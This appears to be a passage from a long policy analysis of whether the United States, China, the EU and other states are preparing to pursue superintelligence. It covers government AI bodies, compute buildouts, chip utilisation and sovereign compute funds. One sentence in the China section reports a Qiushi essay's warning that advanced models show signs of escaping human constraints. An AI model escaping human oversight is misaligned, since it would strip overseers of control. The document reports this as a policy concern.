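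The Force is mainly a coordinating committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, lists three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group will consult companies, consumers and religious organizations and report to Trump and his chief of staff.

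Trump did not say what powers the Force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), and it has no authority in statute (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Security seems to be one of its concerns, since an intelligence chief leads it and a senior Pentagon official is among his deputies. But without legal powers or chips of its own, the Force cannot move data centers from one task to another.

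### What the companies and the officials say they want

OpenAI has said openly that it aims to build superintelligence. In *Reflections*, an essay from January 2025, Altman wrote that the company was beginning to aim past AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, he called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. In October, he set a target of March 2028 for an AI system that could do AI research by itself. OpenAI has also said that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to control it, a condition that would still allow OpenAI to try to build one.

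The American government has made no comparable statement setting superintelligence, in the original sense, as a national goal. The closest was a November 2024 report in which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like program to reach AGI. The commission wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and data center companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give the project the highest priority rating for scarce supplies. Its definition of AGI included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to most definitions of superintelligence.

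Congress has not created such a program. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that attempting one might provoke rivals to sabotage it. Stargate, which private investors fund, came two months after the commission's report, and Genesis came ten months after Stargate. Trump's order for Genesis compares the program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the program's goal is scientific discovery.

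Congress took a smaller step in its defense policy act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including AGI. The committee is supposed to study how such systems might develop and how the military should adopt and control them. A government might set up such a committee simply because it expects companies to build these systems.

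Trump's remarks on AI shifted considerably in the autumn of 2026. The Associated Press reported that on September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord that Fortune described as effectively letting the industry police itself. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance used the event to praise cooperation with the companies rather than regulation. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that the bad elements of AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

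These remarks concern how dangerous AI is and how much the government should regulate it. They don't announce a decision to build superintelligence or to wait. Trump has not even said "not now", as a hedger would. His government has not given an assurance that it isn't pursuing superintelligence, so the disclaimer condition is not met. Nor has it said that it intends to stop short of superintelligence, although a government can intend this without announcing it.

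### Whether the government could take over the chips

The main legal instrument would be the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. It allows the president to put national defense orders ahead of a company's other business, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The original law also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

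A president who wanted to nationalise OpenAI or Oracle would therefore probably need a new law. But the president might be able to use their chips without taking over the companies. Cloud companies sell computing time as a service, and the act lets the government go to the front of the queue as a paying customer. A large enough priority order could push out most other customers without changing who owns the companies. It is much less clear whether the act could also make a company hand over a model's weights or order its researchers to train a new model, and the chips would be of limited use without the weights or the researchers.

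Presidents have so far used the Defense Production Act on AI companies for smaller purposes. The Biden administration used it to make developers report the results of their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). This gave the government information but no computing time, and Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day back in office.

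The act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the company's limits on military use of its models. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) links the dispute to the concerns of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about unchecked government use of AI. The dispute left the two sides further apart. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. This fits poorly with hedging, because a government planning to convert private capacity would not lightly cut its military off from one of the country's strongest developers.

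In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael instead promised to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate with the government. Export controls could make a company lose its foreign customers. That might frighten it into cooperating, but it would not transfer any chips to a government project.

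Officials have also held companies back in other ways. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than thirty people from industry and universities signed a letter in June 2026 asking the administration to free an Anthropic model. They argued that the country needed it to compete internationally and to find weaknesses in its networks. Earlier that month, Trump had signed the order *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (The White House), which acknowledges that advanced AI creates new national security considerations. Keeping a finished model from the public is a form of restraint, but it does not stop the developer from training the next one.

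The best evidence of a conversion plan is the AI Action Plan's recommendation that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies and other owners of computing capacity for priority access in a national emergency. The aim is to let the Pentagon make full use of AI in a major conflict. Such agreements would do much of what a conversion plan requires by settling in advance who gets priority over whom and on what terms.

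However, the recommendation only fits hedging if the Pentagon wants the chips to train a superintelligent system. An army at war would also need a lot of compute to run trained models that translate intercepted messages, search satellite images and plan supplies, and the recommendation's wording fits this use better. Nearly any government that expected to fight with AI would want such an agreement, so the recommendation should raise the probability of hedging only slightly.

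Genesis could be another piece of a plan. PYMNTS reports that the Energy Department had 90 days to catalog government and industry computing resources, and 270 days to demonstrate a first working version of its platform. Those deadlines fell in February and August 2026. The catalog would be useful both for gathering chips in an emergency and for finding computer time for chemists. A working platform would show that the department can run jobs across several owners' machines, which is useful practice for either purpose.

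The government may be making preparations that outsiders cannot see. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its AI strategy as "ad-hoc". A conversion plan could exist in secret, but an ad-hoc strategy suggests there isn't one.

### The commercial explanation

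Commercial reasons are enough to explain Stargate's growth. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published figures for the company's annualised revenue and the electrical capacity of the computing it used. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two.

| Year | Annualised revenue | Computing capacity | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | 0.2 gigawatts | $10 billion |
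| 2024 | $6 billion | 0.6 gigawatts | $10 billion |
| 2025 | over $20 billion | about 1.9 gigawatts | about $10.5 billion |

Revenue and computing capacity grew almost exactly together, as we would expect if customers were buying all that OpenAI could supply. If the ratio held, the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI leased from SB Energy would earn about $100 billion a year. A company that believed this would want the campus even if the federal government had no interest in superintelligence. The figures don't prove that capacity caused the sales, and OpenAI uses part of its computing for research, but they make the investment look like a large business bet.

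Its competitors have made similar bets. In a securities filing that Fortune described in November 2026, Anthropic reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It also had commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the current rate, so the company must expect to grow much more. Governments rarely need to sponsor what investors are so eager to pay for, which may be why Trump offered Stargate permits and publicity instead of money.

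For OpenAI, commerce and the pursuit of superintelligence may be the same thing, since spending on this scale arguably makes sense only if AI becomes vastly more capable than it is now. But the state need not share either motive.

The two explanations imply different behavior if the boom ends. Companies would stop building when they ran out of customers or credit, whereas a hedging government would want to keep the capacity and might pay for it. In November 2025 Friar suggested that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, but soon withdrew the idea. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. His answer suggests that the administration did not consider any one company's data centers a reserve it had to preserve. The administration might change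 its position in a real crisis, though a rescue could also have economic motives.

### Sprinting, or hedging through companies

OpenAI comes close to sprinting toward superintelligence, which it names as its goal. It trains the strongest models it can and is building some of the world's largest clusters to train stronger ones. Its rivals are doing much the same, though they use various names for the goal.

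It is less clear that the United States is sprinting. Narang's sprinters were governments that chose the goal, paid for the work and employed the scientists. Washington has removed regulations, offered land and tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. These measures make the companies faster, and a government that wanted a sprint without paying for one might do the same. But so would a government that only wanted growth and exports, and American officials talk far more about those. The evidence supports a private race with public encouragement, though that may not reassure a foreign government that fears the result.

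The state could still be hedging through the companies instead, since private ownership alone does not rule it out. Japan's electricity companies own most of its civilian plutonium, and Narang still counts Japan as an insurance hedger. But that plutonium stays in storage or goes into reactor fuel, and nobody in Japan is assembling a bomb. American developers are already using their chips for frontier research, so the government can't use those chips to hedge, which would require holding back.

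The same problem arises with the condition that a country have an idea of how to use its position. The United States could not credibly threaten to start pursuing superintelligence if China did, because American companies started long ago and have said so in public. It can still get influence from existing AI, by offering allies access to the chips and models those companies sell or by refusing it.

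Washington has not taken charge of the companies' work itself. A government could deliberately let private firms compete while preparing to merge their projects under its own control once superintelligence seemed close. That would be a hedge over who controls superintelligence, not over whether anyone builds it. In 2024, *Situational Awareness* predicted such a takeover, and the priority access that the AI Action Plan recommends would make one easier.

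The current calls for a takeover come from outside the administration and often have different aims. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, urges the American left to expropriate the AI companies because he considers them dangerous and too close to the security agencies. He wants to take power away from their owners, not to win a race. To show that the state was hedging in this way, an analyst would need to find officials who had decided to wait and a prepared plan for merging the companies' chips, models and staff. The Force might one day be given that job, but its known membership and powers don't suggest that it has the job now.

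## China: East Data West Computing and the national computing network

China's government plans the country's computing capacity much more closely than the American government does. It has chosen the regions where data centers should cluster, set targets for how much capacity they should add, and begun to connect them into one network. This planning grew out of East Data West Computing, a program for storing and processing data from the crowded eastern cities in the west, where land and renewable energy are plentiful. If officials can see and schedule most of the country's AI chips, they may find it easier to use them together on a single project.

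### From western data centers to one network

In May 2021, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and three other departments published a plan for national computing hubs. China Daily (2021) reported that Shen Zhulin, an NDRC director, expected the hubs' data centers to speed up AI, big data and blockchain. Construction started in February 2022. According to Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022), the plan had eight hubs and ten clusters of data centers. Four hubs, in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, would take work that could wait, such as backup and offline analysis. The other four, around the big cities, would serve uses like telemedicine that depend more on the network.

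The planners' reasons were mostly about energy and regional development. Eastern cities were running short of land and power for data centers, and China had promised to limit its carbon emissions. According to Irene and Nick's article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, the east had 80 percent of the country's compute in 2022, while the west had 70 percent of the country's renewable energy. The NDRC also hoped that investment and industry would follow the data centers west.

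The launch came nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Xinhua's account of it does not mention AI. Xinhua's example of a "mega data center" used nearly 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 11 megawatts. The AI buildings now running at one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia have about 15 times that capacity. The NDRC expected demand for computing power to grow by a little over 20 percent a year, but China's AI capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026. Officials preparing for superintelligence would presumably have planned for something bigger.

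A government can turn a civilian program into a hedge partway through, so this program's original purpose doesn't establish its present one. Beijing has revised it several times since ChatGPT appeared. In October 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* called for more "intelligent compute", the Chinese term for capacity suited to AI. That December, five authorities released a plan for a national computing network. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports that by the end of 2025 the hubs were to provide more than 60 percent of new capacity and core technologies were to be "basically safe and reliable".

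In April 2026 the Communist Party's Politburo made the network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. According to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), AI capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June, and more than 70 transmission corridors now connect the hubs with other important regions. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the total is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. The official figure for the end of 2025, in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, somewhat less than the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's data suggest. Unreported smuggled chips could explain the difference, though the two counts may also use different methods.

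Observers disagree about whether the program has moved much computing west. Irene and Nick argue that it mostly hasn't. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, has the most data center capacity in their list of provinces, followed by Guangdong and Jiangsu on the coast. They think the planners overestimated the importance of cheap power. The NDRC had pointed out that electricity can be 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, but when chips and construction are included, it is only about 5 percent of the three-year cost of a large AI site. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) conclude from data on more than 1,000 facilities that policy and demand for AI are now moving the industry inland.

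The newest projects may reconcile these views. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centers in 2025 and has about 12.5 gigawatts running or planned, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the country's 500 AI computing centers. Ulanqab counts as western under the program, but it is fairly close to Beijing. Companies seem to build inland when it suits them, as the commercial explanation predicts.

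### How much capacity is idle

China's data centers are best known for how many of them are underused. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeated a report by *MIT Technology Review*, based on local publications, that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused. Some developers sold their chips because they couldn't find long-term customers. More recent utilization figures are higher but still low.

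| Who measured | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute | Hours of AI chip time used in 2025, as a share of hours available | 36.8% |
| Inspur, a server maker | Average use of AI computing centers | about 30% |
| Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud | Useful output of chips in AI computing centers, as a share of their rated output | under 30% |
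| Leading computing platforms | Use of their own capacity | 90–95% |

The last two rows come from 虎嗅网's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a Chinese article warning of a computing bubble. Zhang reached his figure by multiplying two averages, since chips run at about 60 percent of their rated speed and are about half loaded. A chip that worked all day would still count as only 60 percent utilised, so his figure does not mean that 70 percent of the chips are switched off. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), which calls the idea of a Chinese computing surplus false, counts at least five measures of utilisation. Some are based on whether a rack has any equipment in it, others on whether the owner has paying customers.

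The institute's figure is the most useful for judging how many chips a government could take without displacing existing users, because it counts hours of use. The institute found that about 3.8 billion hours of chip time were available in 2025 and 1.4 billion were used. The 2.4 billion unused hours are equivalent to about 274,000 chips sitting idle all year. If all of them were Huawei's Ascend 910C, one of the better Chinese chips, they would have the computing power of about 210,000 H100s, which is less than that of the two machines announced for Argonne National Laboratory. Many of the idle chips are probably weaker than the 910C.

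By the same arithmetic, the 3.8 billion hours correspond to only about 434,000 chips. Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by March 2026, so the survey evidently leaves out much of the country's computing. It may well leave out the busiest part, since Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that hardly any chips in the company's cloud servers were idle.

*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an Australian analysis in The Strategist, mentions 2025 reports that China planned to sell its surplus computing power in response to the overcapacity. By September 2026 the national computing platform had an online marketplace similar to this, with over 10,000 business users and more than 200 suppliers. An executive at the computer maker Sugon told Xinhua's Chinese service that scheduling work across centers had raised the use of its network from less than half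 to full load (新华社, *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察*, 2026).

That is a company's account of its own business, and the mismatch has not gone away. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication described the real problem as surplus and shortage "at the same time" at an industry meeting in Shanghai in November 2026.

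### A reserve or a glut

China's idle chips are mostly its weaker ones, whereas a government building a reserve for superintelligence would hold back its best chips and rent out the old ones. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced computing is scarce, while weaker equipment sits underused because its software is incompatible or nobody has matched it with customers. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in September Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home.

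Officials didn't have a full inventory either. *全国一体化算力统筹迈出新步伐* (2026), an article in the state-run *Economic Daily* (经济日报), lists scattered sites, unclear inventories and slow monitoring among the problems the national platform is supposed to fix. The platform only achieved nationwide monitoring in September 2026, more than four years after construction began.

Overbuilding by local governments explains the idle centers better. Local officials are judged on investment, racks and rated computing power, which have little to do with the occupancy and cost per model answer that matter to the companies that might use a center. A single county in Shandong, Dong'e, once planned a computing center for 1.5 billion yuan. *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper that Irene and Nick quote, described a center more than 20 kilometers outside a western city that had filled under half its racks,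 used less than 30 percent of its servers' capacity and cost over 30 million yuan a year to run.

Chinese cities have rushed into other industries besides computing. According to 赛格大道, 119 cities name AI in their current five-year plans, and 257 name drones and general aviation. Since cities show the same enthusiasm for small aircraft, idle data centers are probably not a sign of a hedge toward superintelligence.

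Xi Jinping himself asked at a high-level party meeting whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and he warned against officials who invest recklessly and leave others with the debts. Beijing has since restated that data centers should be at least 60 percent utilised, and it discourages new large ones in cities where existing ones are less than half used. The Strategist describes these rules as a retreat from earlier ambitions. The rules would make little sense if the central government had wanted the spare capacity.

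Beijing could still decide to keep the surplus as a reserve, but the chips are getting old. 虎嗅网 puts the interval between chip generations at about 12 months and warns that AI equipment may lose its value within two years, before many centers have earned back what they cost. Current policy is also to find customers for the machines rather than set them aside. The idle centers add a little to China's latent capability, but they are weak evidence that it intends to hedge.

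### Whether scattered sites could train one model

Some official documents do set goals beyond renting out spare machines. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a government action plan for connecting computing power, calls for clusters of 10,000 and even 100,000 chips from different manufacturers to train a single model with up to ten trillion parameters. It sets a 2028 deadline for largely connecting the country's public computing power. If this worked on a large enough scale, Beijing could assemble a big training run from machines that would otherwise be too weak or too far apart to support one.

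Engineers can split the training of one model across sites in two main ways. In data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model, trains it on different data, and regularly exchanges the resulting changes with the others. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the model's layers and passes its results on to the next. *我国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (崔, 2026) reports that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in September that the region around Beijing was exploring both methods. He was speaking of places close enough together for fast connections.

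Over longer distances, the amount of data is a bigger obstacle than the delay. If a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes, one full set of changes is two terabytes, which takes 40 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. If the sites exchange changes after every training step, the chips may spend more time waiting than calculating. Engineers can exchange changes less often, compress them or lay more fiber, but each of these either reduces accuracy or costs money.

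Mixing chips of different speeds causes another kind of waiting. If 1,000 fast chips and 1,000 chips half as fast each get an equal share of the work, the fast ones finish early and wait. Together they do only as much as 1,000 fast chips, wasting a third of their combined capacity. Giving the slower chips less work avoids this in principle, but the software has to handle both types well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for the next few years when they can get them, though they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost. According to 观察者网, a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips may do less than a carefully tuned one of 200.

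Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by an infrastructure vendor, relays the more optimistic claim that a research network across 40 Chinese cities, activated in December 2025, reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Without knowing the size of the model and the number of chips, it is hard to tell what this means for a frontier training run, because a small job that rarely exchanges data could easily reach 98 percent.

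For now, China's largest single sites are probably a better guide to what it could train. The most careful study of one is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye 2026), published by Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye estimated the power capacity of each building on the Inner Mongolian campus from the cooling units in satellite images. They ruled out the northern part because it has too little cooling for modern AI chips. That left four finished buildings with a capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of these seemed to be running, based partly on colored smears that turning cooling fans left in the images.

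They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings contain, assuming that chips are in use four months after they are sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Since a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, the campus has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

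Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one in Ulanqab and another of Huawei's in Wuhu. Even if engineers could join all three sites without loss, their combined capacity would be roughly a fifth of Colossus 2's. Horinger isn't growing quickly either. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

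A lack of chips holds these sites back, not a lack of power, since Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year. AI chips are scarce partly because the fast memory they need is also in short supply. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The search for large sites covered the major hubs but could have missed a hidden one. By August, though, Horinger alone had used about 11 percent of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold in time to install, so a secret site several times larger would use so many that the shortfall in supply would be noticeable. Smuggled foreign chips would be harder to trace.

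### What Beijing and the companies say they want

Beijing's main statement of what it wants from AI is the "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. The policy aims to spread AI through the economy and public services. Its main target is for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In September 2026, Zhong Zhihong, chief engineer of the industry ministry, described the computing network as support for AI Plus and stressed cheaper computing for small businesses. Officials at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 said the aim was to make the network a public utility, as easy to use as a light switch, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

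Local plans have similar priorities. 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan by the government of Chongqing, supports a cluster of at least 10,000 chips in a joint computing base with Xinjiang. It calls this a low-cost "token factory" (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). By 2027 the city wants to be able to schedule computing power equal to about 100,000 H100s and have over 10,000 companies using it. Chongqing is pursuing industrial policy, since it measures success by the number of customers, though the central government may also have other aims.

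Beijing has also become more open about the dangers of AI. The NDRC said on November 3, 2026, that China would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Later that month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on such risks in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

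The essay suggests that people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously, as a government hedging toward it would have to. It also offers a reason to hold back. But the essay is about global governance, and China has long sought more influence over international rules for AI. The essay's warning helps that effort whether or not Beijing has any plans of its own.

Some Chinese companies are as frank as OpenAI about pursuing AGI or superintelligence. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, Wu called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He connected this goal directly to computing, saying that by 2032 the company's data centers would use ten times as much energy as in 2022. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI.

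People disagree about whether China as a country is racing toward AGI. Those who think it is can point to these companies and their spending. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and that for the first time on record all three spent more cash than they took in. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University argue that the Chinese state also supports other routes to general AI, such as brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from their surroundings. If they are right, counting chips would miss part of the effort.

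The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued that there is little evidence of a Chinese national race to AGI, and that American talk of one could bring it about. The adoption targets in AI Plus support this reading. So does Beijing's attempt to slow down local governments, although a country in a race might also want to stop wasting chips on towns that can't use them.

Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge China by its developers or its leadership. The leading Chinese developers are racing, or trying to. The leadership mostly talks about using AI in factories, hospitals and small businesses, and it has not taken over the developers' research or put the country's best chips under one project. If Xi believed that superintelligence was near and would be decisive, one would expect him to have at least pooled the chips. This argument is weaker for China than it would be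 for the United States, because chips are scarce there and a government that badly wanted a giant cluster might still be unable to fill one.

### The test applied to China

Having the means is the condition for hedging that China comes closest to meeting. The Chinese state can reach a larger share of its country's computing than Washington can of its own. State-owned telecom companies own about a third of China's data center capacity, and by July 2026 the national monitoring and scheduling platform had connected to about 70 percent of the country's AI computing. Chinese developers also know how to train strong models. But China lacks enough good chips, and some of those its companies use are in places like Malaysia, where Beijing could not simply requisition them. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies to double the capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts.

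Some pieces of a possible conversion plan exist. The most suggestive is the goal of training one model across different chips, because small businesses have no use for a ten-trillion-parameter training run. The same action plan calls for emergency plans and drills, which can be among the best signs of hedging, but the passage is about keeping the network running and lists the drills beside backup systems and fault monitoring. A drill in which officials interrupted customers to free their chips for a training run would be stronger evidence of hedging.

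The rest of the action plan is about standards, prices and matching buyers with sellers. Preparing for a cutoff of foreign chips also explains the mixed training well, since a country that can't buy enough Nvidia chips has to get its own chips to work together. China also pays up to half the electricity bill of data centers that use domestic chips, which fits the same motive.

The law is less of an obstacle to taking over chips in China than in the United States. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilization, and the courts would be unlikely to stop it. Like other general emergency powers, the law shows that Beijing could take the chips, but it isn't evidence of a plan to do so. A priority rule in the national platform that let officials remove other users from the machines would be better evidence. Chinese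 documents call the platform's function *diaodu*, which can mean ordinary scheduling or the kind of orders that a power grid's control room gives to power stations. The published descriptions of the platform fit ordinary scheduling.

Official documents justify the network by economic growth, energy and technological independence. None of them presents superintelligence as a goal or as something to prepare for, so they don't support the hypothesis that the network is intended as a hedge. China isn't holding back, either. Alibaba and DeepSeek use their best chips to train the strongest models they can, so the problem that rules out hedging with American companies' chips also applies to theirs. It applies less to state-owned capacity, but much of that isn't suited to frontier research anyway.

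No known official statement threatens to build superintelligence if another country does, or offers to refrain in return for something. Beijing has not publicly assured other countries that it isn't seeking superintelligence either, and its warnings about loss of control are not a promise. The coming AI law could change this more than any new data center. If the law required permission for the largest training runs, and officials refused permission while the network kept growing, China would be restraining its developers while keeping the computing capacity to proceed. The NDRC's brief statement does not show that the law will go that far.

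## Sovereign compute funds in Europe, Canada and Asia

*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026), estimates that all countries other than the United States and China together have roughly 10 percent of the world's AI compute. Several of their governments now subsidise or buy what they call sovereign compute, usually on the grounds that they depend too much on American companies. They resemble Narang's insurance hedgers, which rely on a powerful ally and prepare for the loss of its support.

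### What the programs buy

The European Union has the largest program. In July 2026 it invited companies to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centers. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, promises start-ups, researchers and public bodies computing power, including for training frontier models.

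The headline figure for the EU's AI Gigafactories is €30 billion, of which up to €10 billion would be public money and the rest private, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis of the tender documents, reports that the EU has committed only €1 billion, which member states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

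The public money pays for computing time, not construction. Governments promise to buy this time once a site is running, so that its private owners can count on some income. The EU's share of these purchases may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If the EU pays the full 17 percent, member states match it, and governments receive computing time in proportion to their share of the cost, they would control about a third of each gigafactory's computing time and the owners would sell the rest.

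Companies have been slow to bid. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the EU had received no offers and had moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3. Bidders often wait until the last few days, so the lack of offers by then was only weak evidence of low interest. But in late November the EU extended the deadline for the large sites again, to December 30, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). A Czech bidder has until February 4, according to Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026), perhaps because it is applying to build one of the smaller sites. In South Korea, two tenders for the national AI computing center attracted no bidders in 2025, and the government had to offer better terms.

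The table compares the EU's plan with five national ones. Most of the national figures date from 2024 or 2025, and later budgets may have changed them.

| Program | Money | Chips | Operator | Permitted users | Stated purpose | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion planned, €1 billion of EU money committed | At least 600,000 H100-equivalents at full size | Private consortia under EU-controlled leadership | Companies, researchers, public bodies, foreign cloud companies | Technological independence, competitiveness | July–September 2026 |
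| UK Compute Roadmap and Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £2 billion for public compute, up to £500 million for the unit | 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030 | Mainly universities | Researchers, start-ups, public bodies | Research, growth, British AI companies | June–July 2025 |
| Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | C$2 billion over five years | No overall target | Companies and public research bodies | Canadian companies and researchers | Affordable domestic computing | December 2024 |
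| IndiaAI Mission | ₹104 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years | About 38,000, of various types | Private cloud companies | Start-ups, researchers, students, government | Cheap access, Indian models | March 2024 (money), late 2025 (chips) |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030 | 6,128 H200s in ABCI 3.0, a public AI supercomputer | A national research institute | Researchers and companies | Domestic chips and models | November 2024 (money), January 2025 (chips) |
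| South Korea's national AI computing center | About ₩2.5 trillion | 15,000 by 2028, 50,000 by 2030 | Consortium led by Samsung SDS | Companies, universities, government | Domestic models, industrial growth | 2025 |

The sums are not directly comparable. Japan's includes support for chip factories, and less than half of India's is for computing.

### Whether any of them could train a frontier model

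A current frontier cluster, such as Stargate's campus in Abilene, has the computing power of about a million H100s. The next table compares the programs with Abilene and shows how long each would take to repeat the Grok 3 training run, the largest known as of July 2025. The estimates assume 40 percent utilisation and no other users.

Three entries in the table are conversions or estimates. Britain's "AI exaflops" count operations on low-precision numbers, which chips perform faster than operations on high-precision ones. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips and is rated at 21 AI exaflops, so 420 would take about 109,000 such chips. The South Korean entry assumes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Canada has no chip target, but its whole budget would buy about 25,000 H100-equivalents at the gigafactories' planned cost of about €50,000 each.

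| Capacity | H100-equivalents | Share of Abilene | Time to repeat Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 10% | 116 days |
| Seven gigafactories, first phase | 220,000 | 22% | 53 days |
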